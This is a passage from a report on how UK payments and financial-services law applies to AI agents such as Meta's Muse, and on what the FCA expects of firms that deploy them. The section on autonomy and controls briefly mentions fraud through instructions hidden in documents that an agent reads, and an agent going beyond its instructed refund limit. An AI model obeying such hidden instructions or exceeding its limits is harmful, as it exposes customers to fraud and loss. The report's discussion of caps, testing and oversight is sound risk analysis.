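Because of the third limit, the argument fails for many personal agents. Neither of these services requires a company to hold money, so without this limit their providers could often have called themselves technical suppliers and avoided regulation. The FCA's *PERG 15.5 Negative scope/exclusions* states, in its answer on this exclusion, that providers of the two services are not technical service providers. For payments, the FCA's November warning about labels therefore restates what the legislation had already established.

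The exclusion still covers companies that support an authorised firm. A business that obtains and processes account data for a registered provider, but does not give the information to the customer, is a technical service provider. The registered firm is responsible for complying with the Regulations. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells its model to an authorised payment company would not normally need permission, but it would need permission if it put the model in its own consumer app and connected the app to people's bank accounts.

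Companies might also consider the exclusion for commercial agents, which covers payments made through an agent (here meaning a person or business acting for another) with authority to negotiate or conclude a purchase for either the buyer or the seller, but not both. The FCA says that authority to conclude a purchase means being able to bind the buyer or seller, and that providing the technical means to place an order is not enough. A company whose software prepares a basket for the user to approve would struggle to meet this test, and it would not qualify for the exclusion if it also acted for the shops.

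### Four ways to build an agent

The table applies these rules to four designs. The final column shows how far the answer depends on inference.

| What the agent does | Who provides the regulated payment service | Can its maker rely on a partner? | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a statement that the user uploads | Nobody | It does not need one | Close inference from FCA guidance |
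| Connects to bank accounts | The business that gives the user the information | Yes, within limits | Mostly settled by FCA guidance |
| Enters a stored card at a checkout | The card issuer and the shop's payment provider | Yes | FCA guidance covers similar services; its application to Muse is inference |
| Sends a bank transfer | The business that starts the payment | Yes, if the partner really provides the service | The Regulations settle the need for permission, but not how to divide the roles |

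The FCA says that whether a service provides account information depends on whether payment accounts have been accessed. Someone who downloads a statement and gives it to a chatbot has accessed the account themselves. The same presumably applies to a statement that an agent finds in the user's inbox. What the agent says about the statement might still be regulated advice.

The answer probably changes if the agent logs in to the bank's website as the user, or works in a browser where the user has already logged in. The agent itself is then reading the account, even though its maker never built a banking feature. A company with a general-purpose browsing agent could therefore start providing account information by accident unless it stops the agent from opening banking sites.

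The maker of an agent that reads a connected account could register as an account information provider. It could also work with a firm that already has permission, but buying a data feed from that firm is not enough. The FCA says that if firm A passes account data to firm B, and firm B uses it to provide an account information service to its own customers, firm B needs its own permission.

Alternatively, firm B can act as firm A's agent, again in the older sense, and show firm A's service inside its own app, perhaps with firm A's branding. The customer's contract for the service must be with firm A, and it must be clear to the customer that firm B is acting for firm A. Firm A must also put firm B on the FCA's register. A technology company that wants its AI agent to look like a single product might dislike these conditions.

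Suppliers already offer developers such connections. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, a guide for developers, describes a function that reads transactions and balances from accounts the customer chooses to share, so that an agent can answer questions about spending. If a developer offered this in the UK and its agent answered under the developer's own brand, the developer would look a lot like firm B. Whether it needed its own permission would depend on the contracts and on what the customer saw.

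Of the three designs that need access to accounts or payment details, a stored card gives the maker the best chance of avoiding authorisation. The FCA says a service does not initiate a payment if it sends a payer's card details and payment order to the payer's provider without obtaining personalised security credentials, such as a password the provider uses to check who is paying.

Muse seems to be even further from payment initiation. In September, Stripe said of the US service that Muse never sees the user's underlying payment details. At shops that accept Link, Muse pays with a method the user has saved in Link. For other shops, Link issues a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains that the agent enters this card's number in the shop's ordinary card form. According to GeekRadar, Muse also supports Shop Pay, which uses details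 stored with Shopify.

If the UK version works in the same way, Meta probably does not provide a payment service at the checkout, but the virtual card's issuer probably does, because it gives the payer an instrument for making payments. Stripe's announcement does not name the issuer. According to Stripe's *Authorised Payment Services*, its British company, Stripe Payments UK, has FCA authorisation to issue electronic money and carry out payments, so Meta at least has a suitable potential partner.

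Linking a bank account does not necessarily change this. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that either a card or a bank account can back the one-time card. A user might think the agent is paying from their bank when it has only entered a card number.

Meta would be in a weaker position if Muse took a one-time passcode from the user's email and entered it to complete a payment, because Meta might then possess a security credential and the FCA's example would no longer help. A company whose agent can access both inboxes and checkouts would be wise to prevent this. Card networks are also adding controls. Freshfields describes single-purpose tokens for agents, with spending limits that the consumer sets, and payment systems that admit only registered AI agents.

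**Starting a bank transfer** for a user is payment initiation, so the business that provides this service needs full authorisation. An agent's maker can avoid needing its own authorisation if a partner provides the service. Stripe's British company, for example, offers payment initiation under an agreement made directly with the user (Stripe, 2025). The agent could prepare the payment and then pass the user to the partner, which would ask for consent and send the order to the bank.

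The FCA explains which business in a chain needs permission for account information, but gives no equivalent explanation in its answer on payment initiation. It is therefore unclear how much the maker can do before it becomes the provider itself. If the AI agent chooses the recipient, the amount and the moment of payment, and the partner only transmits the order, the FCA could reasonably argue that the maker is offering to start payments and that the partner only supplies the connection to the bank. This argument would be stronger if the customer had never heard of the partner.

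The safest arrangement short of full authorisation is probably for the partner to register the maker as its agent and contract directly with each customer. The maker could then offer only the partner's service, and would commit an offence under regulation 139 if it presented itself as a payment provider.

An authorised payment initiation firm could also build the AI agent itself. The same company would then run the agent and hold the permission, so there would be no dispute about which company was the provider. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects AI to expand what these firms do, perhaps to include interpreting what a customer wants over time and managing recurring or conditional payments.

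### Plans to replace the Regulations

These definitions may change. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledges that the Regulations predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" agents. It asks whether the definitions of payment initiation and account information remain fit for purpose. It also asks how the rules should adapt, mentioning authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments.

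The consultation closed on 6 October. The existing Regulations were still in force later that month and firms' obligations had not changed, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026). The Treasury still has to respond and then change the law through secondary legislation, so a company planning to launch in early 2027 should use the current definitions.

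The Treasury's proposed list of activities keeps payment initiation and account information, and does not add an entry for AI agents. It would separate issuing payment instruments from processing payments for shops, which would slightly help a wallet company that only issues them. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks a new regulated category for payments initiated by agents could emerge. Such a category might be useful for the transfer design, where current law does not make clear how much the agent's maker can do.

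The Treasury wants to move much of the detail of payments regulation into FCA rules but keep the perimeter in legislation. The FCA could then change the conditions for payment firms more quickly, but it still could not decide who needs permission. An earlier government package, covered in The Paypers' *UK government unveils payments regulation modernisation package*, proposed bringing payments into the wider framework for financial services. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026) found it unclear whether the perimeter provisions would move into the Financial Services and Markets Act. If they did, the consequences of breaching the general prohibition, including unenforceable agreements, might extend to unauthorised payment services.

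In March, Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026) suggested that the FCA could deal with agents' payments as part of the Treasury's reform. By October, the FCA was planning a framework for agentic finance that would cover agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

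Two of the Treasury's proposals could affect AI agents even if the definitions stay the same. Both concern open banking, the system through which customers let other companies see their bank accounts or start payments from them. The first would give payment initiation firms a new right to set up variable recurring payments, in which the customer agrees to a series of payments whose amount and timing can vary. This would suit an agent that acts within preset limits. The second would keep requiring certain banks to let customers move money automatically between their own accounts, free of charge, which an agent looking for better savings rates would need.

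The second proposal would let the FCA decide whether banks may charge for some of the basic access they now provide free. The Treasury wants to protect small financial technology firms that depend on free access, but it is aware of concerns about large companies using it on a huge scale. A personal agent that checked millions of people's balances throughout the day would be an obvious candidate for charges, so a company of Meta's size could get permission to read accounts and still face a substantial bill.

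## When an agent that advises, arranges or promotes needs authorisation

A company with permission to start payments needs separate permission to advise on investments or introduce people to lenders. Of the activities listed in the Regulated Activities Order, the five most likely to cover what an AI agent does are advising on investments, arranging deals in them, managing them, credit broking and insurance distribution. Developers will usually encounter advice first, because a company can give it before its agent takes any action.

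### What counts as investment advice

Article 53 of the Order covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. It does not cover general advice. The FCA's PERG 8.26 gives the example of advice to invest in Japan rather than Europe. If the adviser then names a Japanese share, the earlier general advice becomes part of the regulated advice. Conversations with chatbots often move from a broad question to a product in this way.

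The investment must also be of a listed kind, such as a share, a fund or a pension. An ordinary savings account is not, so an agent that tells someone which account pays the most interest is not giving investment advice, however much information it has about them. The FCA noted in its March 2026 perimeter report that even savings platforms do not need authorisation solely for placing customers' money with several banks. But advice on everyday money questions can still be regulated. For example, advising a borrower on how to pay off a particular credit card debt can be debt counselling, which is a separate regulated activity.

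According to the FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, advice requires an element of opinion, while information consists of facts or figures. For example, "Fund A charges 0.2% a year and fund B charges 0.9%" is information, but "Fund A is better value" is advice. Choosing which facts to show can also amount to advice if the choice involves a value judgement and tends to influence the decision. If an investor asks for a recommendation, as people often do with chatbots, the FCA thinks any response is likely to be advice.

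A personal recommendation is a narrower category. The adviser recommends a particular step with a particular investment, and either presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

| What the agent tells the user | Company with no authorisation | Firm authorised for another activity on the list |
|---|---|---|
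| "Index funds usually charge less than actively managed funds" | Not regulated advice | Not regulated advice |
| "Fund A is good value", shown to every user | Regulated advice | Not regulated advice |
| "You won't need this money for 20 years, so fund A would suit you" | Regulated advice | Regulated advice |

The middle row shows that an unauthorised company faces a wider definition of advice than most authorised firms do. According to the FCA, an amendment to the Order narrowed the definition for those firms on 3 January 2018. The narrower definition applies only to firms with permission for at least one regulated activity other than advising, as the FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* explains. A stockbroker's AI agent could therefore publish a list of funds it rates as good value even if the stockbroker has no permission to advise. A technology company that published the same list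 would probably need authorisation.

This is less unfair than it sounds, because the stockbroker must still follow the Consumer Duty and the FCA's other rules, which the technology company does not. But it could easily mislead developers, because much of what banks and their lawyers write about advice concerns personal recommendations, the test that matters to banks. A start-up that copied a bank's approach could think it was safe as long as it never personalised anything. Authorisation under the payments regime would not help, because the narrower definition applies only to firms authorised under the Financial Services and Markets Act.

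The main exclusion is for newspapers, broadcasts and regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy investments. A company behind a general chatbot might argue that it runs such a service. The chatbot's principal purpose may well be something else, but the exclusion seems designed for material published to many people, and an answer written for one user fits it poorly.

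### How personal context changes an answer

Personalised context makes the legal questions harder, as Stan also reported, because it can turn a general answer into a recommendation. Suppose a user asks whether global index funds are any good. A model with no information about the user might explain what the funds are and what they cost. A model with access to the user's age, salary and pension provider from earlier conversations might instead make a personal recommendation, saying that a particular fund in the user's pension scheme would suit someone 30 years from retirement.

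Personal facts alone do not make an answer regulated advice. In its worked examples, the FCA considers an algorithm that builds a model portfolio from a customer's answers to an online questionnaire about their finances, objectives and experience. The result is a personal recommendation if it names specific investments, but unregulated generic advice if it shows only percentages for different asset classes or industries. An AI model could therefore use extensive personal information without giving regulated advice, provided it never singled out an investment, though in practice having more information makes it easier to name one.

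Whether there is a personal recommendation also depends on how the model uses the facts. The FCA does not see one when a website lets customers filter funds by, for instance, their chosen level of risk. It probably does when the filter takes account of their age, relationship, career plans and other assets. An agent with access to someone's email and bank accounts could collect all of these facts without asking any questions.

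The FCA also thinks that filtering by phone or face to face is more likely to lead to advice than the same process online. A conversation feels more personal, and the firm cannot control it as tightly. Online, customers can stop, start again and change their answers out of curiosity. A chatbot is probably closer to the phone call, because it addresses users individually and its maker cannot predict exactly what it will write, although users can still start again whenever they like.

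A company would also struggle to argue that its model recommended a fund by mistake. Under FCA guidance dated 27 March 2026, a firm can count as presenting an investment as suitable even if the investment is unsuitable and the firm does not believe it is suitable. The model's answer to the customer matters more than the opinion of anyone at the company about the fund. The company would be wise to record what information the model had about a user when it answered, because otherwise the company might be unable to show whether the answer relied on the user's circumstances.

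### Targeted support

Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer targeted support, a regulated activity that falls between general information and personal advice. The firm makes suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a pension provider might identify customers who are withdrawing money so fast that they will probably run out, and suggest a lower rate to all of them.

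Before the change, such help could easily turn into advice. In one of the FCA's examples, a pension firm tells a customer that it has chosen certain options because they are relevant to people of a similar age and attitude to risk. The FCA thinks that if this is advice at all, it is probably a personal recommendation. The example is close to what targeted support allows. But the FCA has not yet updated its perimeter guidance to cover targeted support, so firms should not rely on the older examples alone.

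AI agents could make targeted support much cheaper to deliver. An agent could ask the questions needed to place a customer in a group, then pass on the suggestion the firm had prepared for that group. The difficulty would be stopping the agent from tailoring the suggestion to the individual. If the customer mentioned a divorce and the agent adjusted the suggestion to account for it, the firm might have moved from targeted support to a personal recommendation, which requires a different permission.

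The new regime does not help a technology company that wants to avoid authorisation, because targeted support itself requires permission.

### Do general-purpose chatbots already give regulated advice?

The FCA wrote in the March report that people who use general-purpose language models for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice" and have no protection from the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. It thinks a model deployed specifically to give financial advice is likely to need authorisation. It repeated this distinction in August.

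Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this position deserves serious scrutiny, and tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice.

Fatchett has a good argument, because the text of article 53 contains no exception for general-purpose tools. If someone asks a chatbot which of two funds to buy and it picks one, the answer looks like advice on the merits of a particular investment.

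The FCA's best argument comes from its own test, under which a statement is advice if an impartial observer, taking account of the context, would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood it as advice. Someone who uses a general tool for everything from recipes to homework might not reasonably think they have consulted an investment adviser. The company could also argue that it does not give investment advice by way of business, because such conversations are a small part of what it does.

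Both arguments weaken as people come to rely on these tools and companies build financial features into them. A company that markets its chatbot as a money coach, or adds a button for buying the fund under discussion, can hardly claim that finance is incidental. Most agents of the kind the FCA described in November would therefore get little help from its position on general-purpose models. Mills also said that continuous and adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice (Insurance Journal, 2026).

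The law is unlikely to change soon. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The government has not ruled out new legislation. At a meeting in April, the responsible minister and the FCA's chief executive agreed to study how AI affects the perimeter (HM Treasury, 2026).

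### Whether a disclaimer takes a service outside regulation

In her October speech, Rusu asked the companies behind general-purpose chatbots to add clear disclaimers to what their models write about money. She set no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*. In November the FCA repeated the request and also asked for safeguards.

The FCA had evidence that people misunderstand what protection they have when they use AI for financial information or advice. On 24 July it surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and around a third wrongly thought they could get compensation if AI advice went wrong. The survey for the Mills Review, which had a broader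 sample, found that only 40% correctly said there was no formal route for recourse over investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

A clear disclaimer could correct some of these beliefs, but it has only a limited effect on whether the company needs authorisation. Under the FCA's guidance, an adviser who tells a customer that an investment is a very good buy is still giving advice if they add that the decision is the customer's, or that they don't know the customer's current finances. A chatbot that recommends a fund and ends with "this is not financial advice" is in much the same position.

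Disclaimers can matter in borderline cases. When a customer asks a purely factual question, the FCA considers whether the firm makes clear that it does not give advice. In another FCA example, a firm reminds pension customers that they have not raised their contributions for five years. The FCA thinks this is unlikely to be regulated advice, partly because the firm presents the information neutrally and tells customers to get advice elsewhere. The disclaimer helps in this example because it is consistent with the rest of the firm's conduct.

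Safeguards can do more than a disclaimer for the company's legal position, because they change what the service does. A company could train its model to compare the charges of two funds without choosing between them, then test whether it still avoids choosing when users push for an answer. The disclaimer is accurate if the model passes. If users can get a recommendation by asking three times, the company would probably be better off fixing the model than rewriting the disclaimer.

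### Arranging and managing investments

**Arranging deals in investments** covers two kinds of arrangements under article 25 of the Order. The first kind brings about a particular transaction. An agent that fills in a fund application and sends it to the fund's provider would normally be covered. The second kind is made with a view to people buying or selling investments, such as a service that regularly channels users to a share-dealing platform. This kind can be covered even if no particular purchase follows.

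A company does not arrange deals merely by providing a means for the parties to communicate, so the maker of an email program is not arranging deals when someone uses it to order shares. An agent that chooses the platform and completes the form does more than provide a means of communication. Another exclusion covers introductions to an authorised firm for independent advice. A chatbot that suggests seeing an independent financial adviser and supplies contact details could probably rely on it.

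A further exclusion applies to certain deals made through an authorised firm when the customer is not seeking advice from the arranger. The arranger loses the exclusion if it keeps a commission from someone other than the customer. This makes the exclusion harder to rely on for agents that are free to use, because their makers may well depend on such commissions.

**Managing investments** means using discretion to manage someone else's assets, where those assets include shares, funds or similar investments. An agent has no discretion if the user tells it to put £100 into fund A on the first of each month. If the user tells it to invest £100 a month in whatever looks best, the company behind the agent is probably managing investments.

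Many agents will fall somewhere in between. For example, the user might set a level of risk and a list of permitted funds, and the agent might choose among them. The agent still has some discretion, as traditional investment managers do when they work within limits set by their clients. Copy trading, in which a customer's account automatically repeats another trader's deals, is a useful guide. The FCA treats it as managing investments when the account holder does not have to do anything before each trade. An approval step like Muse's would help a company argue that the user makes the decisions, although the company might still be advising and arranging.

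The main exclusion is for someone who manages assets under a power of attorney and leaves the routine decisions to an authorised firm. It would not cover a company whose agent makes those decisions.

### Credit broking and insurance distribution

**Credit broking** is easy to do without realising it. When an individual wants credit, it includes introducing them to a lender or another credit broker, presenting a credit agreement to them, and helping with the preparatory work. If someone tells an agent they need £3,000 for a new boiler and the agent sends their details to a lender, the agent's maker has probably made an introduction.

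The exclusion for unpaid work covers only the later steps, such as preparatory work, not the introduction itself. An agent that sends people to lenders without charging anyone can therefore still be credit broking if its maker does this by way of business.

Buy now, pay later credit, which came under FCA regulation on 15 July 2026, is an obvious risk for shopping agents. Shops can generally offer it at the checkout without becoming credit brokers, but this exclusion is for the seller of the goods, which an agent's maker usually isn't. The maker can argue that the shop made the introduction if the agent only shows the payment options on the shop's page and the user picks one. That argument is much weaker if the agent suggests spreading the cost and starts the application.

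**Insurance distribution** includes advising on policies, arranging them and helping customers with claims. The business test depends on remuneration, so a commission from an insurer would normally satisfy it. If an agent detects that a car insurance policy is about to expire, compares quotes and buys the cheapest, its maker is arranging insurance. The maker may also be advising if the agent has judged which policy is better. Advice about a particular insurance policy also falls under article 53.

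A company that only passes on information about policies or insurers, and takes no other step towards a sale, may be able to use an exclusion. The exclusion would cover a list of insurers' phone numbers, but not a comparison service that takes the user's details and lets them buy a policy.

### Promotions, social media and paid placement

A company can avoid all five activities and still break the restriction on financial promotions, which covers many loans as well as investments. A promotion must contain an invitation or inducement, which requires some element of persuasion. An agent that neutrally states a fund's charges is not promoting it, but writing "now would be a great time to open an account with this broker" probably counts as promotion, even if no person at the company saw it.

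Paid placement can be a financial promotion without being advice. In one of the FCA's examples, an investment platform shows everyone the same banner of sponsored products and products on which it has negotiated a discount. The FCA does not regard this as advice. It states that its examples do not consider whether anything is a financial promotion, but a sponsored banner for a fund usually would be.

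An agent's answer could be both advice and a promotion. Suppose a user asks for the best funds for a beginner, and the agent shows three whose managers have paid to be included. Under the FCA's guidance, information can be advice when a person selects it in a way that tends to influence the recipient. The user would take the list as a judgement about quality because they asked for the best funds. Labelling the results as paid would be fairer to the user and would make the list look less like an opinion, but it would still be a promotion.

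An authorised firm might also be unable to approve the agent's messages. The FCA's rules bar firms from approving promotions made during an interactive dialogue, such as a phone call. A chatbot conversation is interactive, but it is unclear whether it falls under this ban. Under the Financial Promotion Order, a record that the recipient can consult later is a sign that a message is not part of a live dialogue, and most chatbots keep such a record.

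Social media platforms have their own exemption. A business that only transmits other people's material is a "mere conduit" and is not responsible for any promotion in it. The exemption applies only if someone else devised the whole message and the platform does not select or change it. A platform whose agent picks out an influencer's post about a share and summarises it for the user would find it very hard to meet these conditions.

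The FCA can put influencers on its warning list and take action over unlawful promotions, but its chief executive told the Treasury in April that it cannot force platforms to remove content. The Online Safety Act gives platforms duties on fraudulent advertising, but the FCA complains of a loophole for user-generated content, such as adverts that influencers post for sponsors. An agent that is trained on such posts or searches them could repeat their claims to someone who has never heard of the influencer. If it did so in a way that encouraged the user to invest, the company behind the agent could itself be making an unlawful promotion.

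### Companies based abroad

A foreign company can carry on regulated business in the UK over the internet without an office there. Whether it needs authorisation depends partly on the activity, because the exclusion for overseas persons can cover advising on investments and arranging deals, but not managing investments or credit broking.

For advice, it matters how the user reached the company. Someone in Leeds who finds an American chatbot unprompted and asks about a fund has probably made what the Order calls a legitimate approach. It would be different if the company had attracted the user with unlawful promotions, or if its agent had started the conversation by suggesting an investment. Agents that offer ideas unasked, as Meta says Muse does, are therefore riskier for a foreign company than agents that wait for a question.

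A foreign company whose agent manages investments would have to argue that the management takes place abroad, perhaps because its staff and systems are there. This argument may work for a traditional fund manager in New York, but it is harder to apply to software that runs in several countries at once and acts on a UK customer's account. The argument looks weaker still for credit broking if the agent introduces a borrower to a lender and both are in the UK.

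The FCA is uneasy about the exclusion because it generally does not oversee the companies that rely on it and often does not know who they are. It is most concerned about those that do a large part of their business in the UK, and has asked for powers to get more information from them. A popular foreign AI agent could be doing a large part of its business in the UK within months of launch.

### One product, four releases

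Suppose that an unauthorised company in Manchester launches a money app with an AI agent and adds one function at a time.

| Release | What the agent does | Does the company need authorisation? | Likely activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains how funds work and lists those available | No, if it stays neutral | None |
| 2 | Ranks the funds for the user | Yes | Advising on investments |
| 3 | Passes the user to a lender | Yes, with another permission | Credit broking |
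| 4 | Invests each month without asking | Yes, with further permissions | Managing investments, if the agent chooses what to buy |

**Release 1** resembles the FCA's example of a website that explains asset classes and risks, and lists investments without comment. The company is not advising. But unlike that website, the app is interactive, so users can ask "which of these would you pick?" If the agent answers, the company may have moved to the next stage without a new release. The company should also check that the list does not amount to a promotion, especially if fund managers pay to be on it.

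**Release 2 is the first to need authorisation.** The agent gives an opinion about particular investments to someone who may buy them. Because the company is unauthorised, it needs authorisation whether or not the ranking is personal. Ranking the funds in the same order for everyone, based on the company's view of their value, would probably be enough to require it. An agent that also takes account of the user's age and savings is making personal recommendations.

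The company could avoid this by changing how the ranking works. The FCA does not generally regard it as advice when customers filter investments by simple objective factors like price. Displaying a widely used star rating from an unconnected company, without endorsing it, is also unlikely to be advice. Users would still get a useful answer if they asked for the cheapest global funds, but not if they asked for the best ones.

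**Release 3** requires permission for credit broking, because sending the user to a lender is an introduction. Permission to advise on investments would not cover it. The lender also has a reason to check that the company is authorised, because loans that come through an unauthorised broker may be unenforceable.

The permissions needed for **Release 4** depend on who makes the decisions. If the customer has chosen the fund and the amount, the agent is carrying out a standing instruction, and the company is more likely to be arranging deals than managing investments. If the agent picks the fund each month, the company needs permission to manage investments. It may also need permission to deal in investments as the customer's agent, in the older legal sense, and taking the money from the customer's bank could be a payment initiation service.

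The company would have to start working on authorisation well before release 2. A developer who assumes that only agents that move money need authorisation might wait until release 4, by which time the company could have been committing an offence since release 2.

### What the maker can do

The company can **apply for authorisation**. It needs permission for each regulated activity and must show the FCA that it has suitable staff, money and controls. A company that wants to rank funds without personalising its answers can ask for permission limited to that kind of advice.

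Whether a company needs permission to advise can also depend, oddly, on which permissions it already has. As article 53 is worded, a company with permission for credit broking does not give regulated advice when it shows everyone the same ranking. If the company in Manchester had first obtained permission to introduce customers to lenders, it could later have added a general ranking of funds without permission to advise. It would still have had to follow the FCA's rules, and it would have needed permission to advise as soon as it personalised the ranking.

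The company could **partner with an authorised firm**. For example, an investment adviser could provide the recommendations and license the company's technology. This works best when the adviser really controls the service and the customer knows who is giving the advice. Partnering is harder for loans, because introducing a user to a lender or credit broker is itself credit broking, even if that firm is authorised. The partner would have to deal with the user before any introduction, perhaps by running that part of the app.

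The company could **become an appointed representative** of an authorised firm, called the principal, which would accept responsibility for the company's regulated business. This could suit releases 2 and 3, but not the full version of release 4, because the exemption does not let appointed representatives manage investments. An appointed representative is exempt rather than authorised, so the wider definition of advice appears to apply to it.

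This route may become stricter. The FCA worries that it has limited ability to check whether a firm is fit to act as a principal, and that some customers of appointed representatives cannot take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In February 2026 the Treasury consulted on requiring new principals to get a specific permission, applying some of the SM&CR to appointed representatives and extending the Ombudsman's coverage. Whether or not the rules change, a principal would want to know how the agent behaves before accepting responsibility for thousands of conversations that nobody at the firm will read.

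The cheapest option is to remove the function that needs authorisation, which makes sense for a company that doesn't want to be in finance. The agent could instead describe a mix of asset classes without naming funds, filter by price, or tell the user to contact a lender directly. Deleting a button is not enough if the underlying model can still recommend a fund when asked, so the company would have to block that behaviour in the model or around it, and retest it whenever the model changed.

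## What the FCA expects of authorised firms that deploy agents

An authorised firm does not normally need the FCA's approval to launch an AI agent, provided the agent stays within the firm's permissions. The firm decides whether the agent is ready and is responsible for the results. According to Albu, the FCA's main message to these firms in November was that they and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm builds the AI system or buys it.

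General consumer law is similar. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, official guidance for all businesses, says a business is as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if someone else designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

The comparison with an employee is less helpful for supervision. A bank that has interviewed a new employee and checked references can expect that person to behave much the same from week to week, but a supplier can change the model behind an agent overnight. The new version may repeat the same mistake with every customer.

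The FCA's position leaves responsibility with the firm that deploys the agent. If responsibility passed to the supplier, customers would depend on a company they did not choose and have no contract with. The position may still seem harsh on small firms. A large bank might persuade an AI company to give it notice of changes, while a mortgage broker with 12 staff will probably have to accept the standard terms. But the broker controls how much power the agent gets. If it cannot find out how the model behaves, it can let the agent draft emails and have someone check them before they go out.

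### Autonomy, risks and controls

According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their AI systems have, what risks the systems create, and which controls they need in real time and in stress situations.

An agent's autonomy depends on what it is able to do, which may be more than its instructions allow. Suppose a bank tells an agent never to refund more than £100 but gives it a login that can refund £10,000. Nothing then prevents a £10,000 mistake unless the model follows the instruction. A cap in the payment system would work however the model behaved, so it is the better control, particularly for a firm that knows little about the model.

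Human approval can also make an agent look less autonomous than it is. If an employee approves 99.8% of the agent's proposals after looking at each for three seconds, the agent is making the decisions in practice. A firm could check for this by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

The risks include ordinary errors, unfair treatment of some customers, and fraud through instructions hidden in documents the agent reads. The FCA's Jessica Rusu told Reuters in December 2025 that agents' speed, autonomy and interactions with other agents magnify risks to governance and financial stability. A firm therefore has to assess the risks each agent poses to a single customer and to thousands at once.

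A real-time control has to work before the harm occurs or while it is still small. Spending caps and automatic blocks can do this, but a monthly report to a committee comes too late. Some controls are much weaker under stress. If a bank's app fails and complaints rise tenfold, employees who can properly check 200 draft replies a day will have 2,000 to check. They can let the queue grow or approve replies without reading them. Switching the agent off would not help much if the bank had already cut the team that used to do the work.

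### The Consumer Duty applied to a firm's own agent

Under the Consumer Duty, whether harm was foreseeable depends on what the firm knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time, so a firm is not liable for every bad result. A bank might be able to say that it could not have predicted a particular strange answer, but it could hardly claim not to have known that language models sometimes invent facts.

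Customers must also be able to understand what they are agreeing to. Business Quarter wrote that, for agents, this includes how customers authorise transactions and how well they understand the authority they have delegated. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026), written for the insurance trade, reported that the FCA also stressed transparent communication. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* refers firms to its Handbook and its formal guidance on the Duty for the detailed requirements.

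A bank could test this fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred customers, after they set up a savings agent, whether the agent can move money without checking with them first. If a third get the answer wrong, the bank has a problem, even if they all ticked a box to accept the terms.

The Duty also covers customer support. Customers who are unhappy with an agent need a way to get help without relying on that agent, and turning the agent off should be no harder than turning it on. This matters most for vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill or recently bereaved, because they may give up sooner.

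Firms then have to monitor whether customers are getting good outcomes. On 27 July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms do this. The FCA expects a proportionate approach, and smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and deal with harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). For an agent, the choice of indicators matters more than their number. Tasks completed and average time per task are easy to measure, but an agent that wrongly rejects claims quickly would score well on both.

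If monitoring shows that the firm has harmed customers, the firm must put things right even if nobody has complained, with compensation where appropriate. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

### Which manager answers for the agent

The SM&CR has no separate manager role for AI. Responsibility depends on the area of business, so the senior manager in charge of customer operations would normally answer for an agent that handles complaints. The managers responsible for technology and risk may have duties too, so each manager may assume another is watching the agent. A firm can avoid this by naming one owner before launch and writing down what the others must do.

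Some banks also have to consider the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk management, SS1/23, which Addleshaw Goddard included in a survey of UK regulators' material on AI. The statement covers banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it doesn't apply to a mortgage broker. These banks should give a senior manager overall responsibility for their approach to model risk, and have people who did not build a model check it.

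A senior manager does not break the rules just because an agent harms someone. When a firm breaches a requirement in the manager's area, the regulator has to show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The test depends heavily on the facts of each case, and nobody yet knows how a tribunal would apply it to an AI agent.

An older case about ordinary software gives some guidance. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly. The bank had not, for example, obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A manager who relied on an AI company's statement that its latest model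 was safe would be in a similar position.

Weekly updates make the question harder, because a full review of a model can take longer than a week. Nobody could reasonably expect the manager to repeat the review 52 times a year. The manager could reasonably be expected to arrange something quicker:

- a contract that gives notice of changes, and ideally lets the firm stay on an older version for a while
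- a fixed set of test cases that the firm runs on every new version
- a gradual release, starting with a small share of customers
- a way to go back to the previous version within minutes

If the supplier will not agree to give notice, the firm can still run the tests every night and look for changes in the answers. A firm that can do neither would struggle to defend letting the agent act without approval. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the SM&CR and the Consumer Duty apply to autonomous AI. Managers would benefit most from guidance on how much testing is enough.

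### What a firm must know about its supplier

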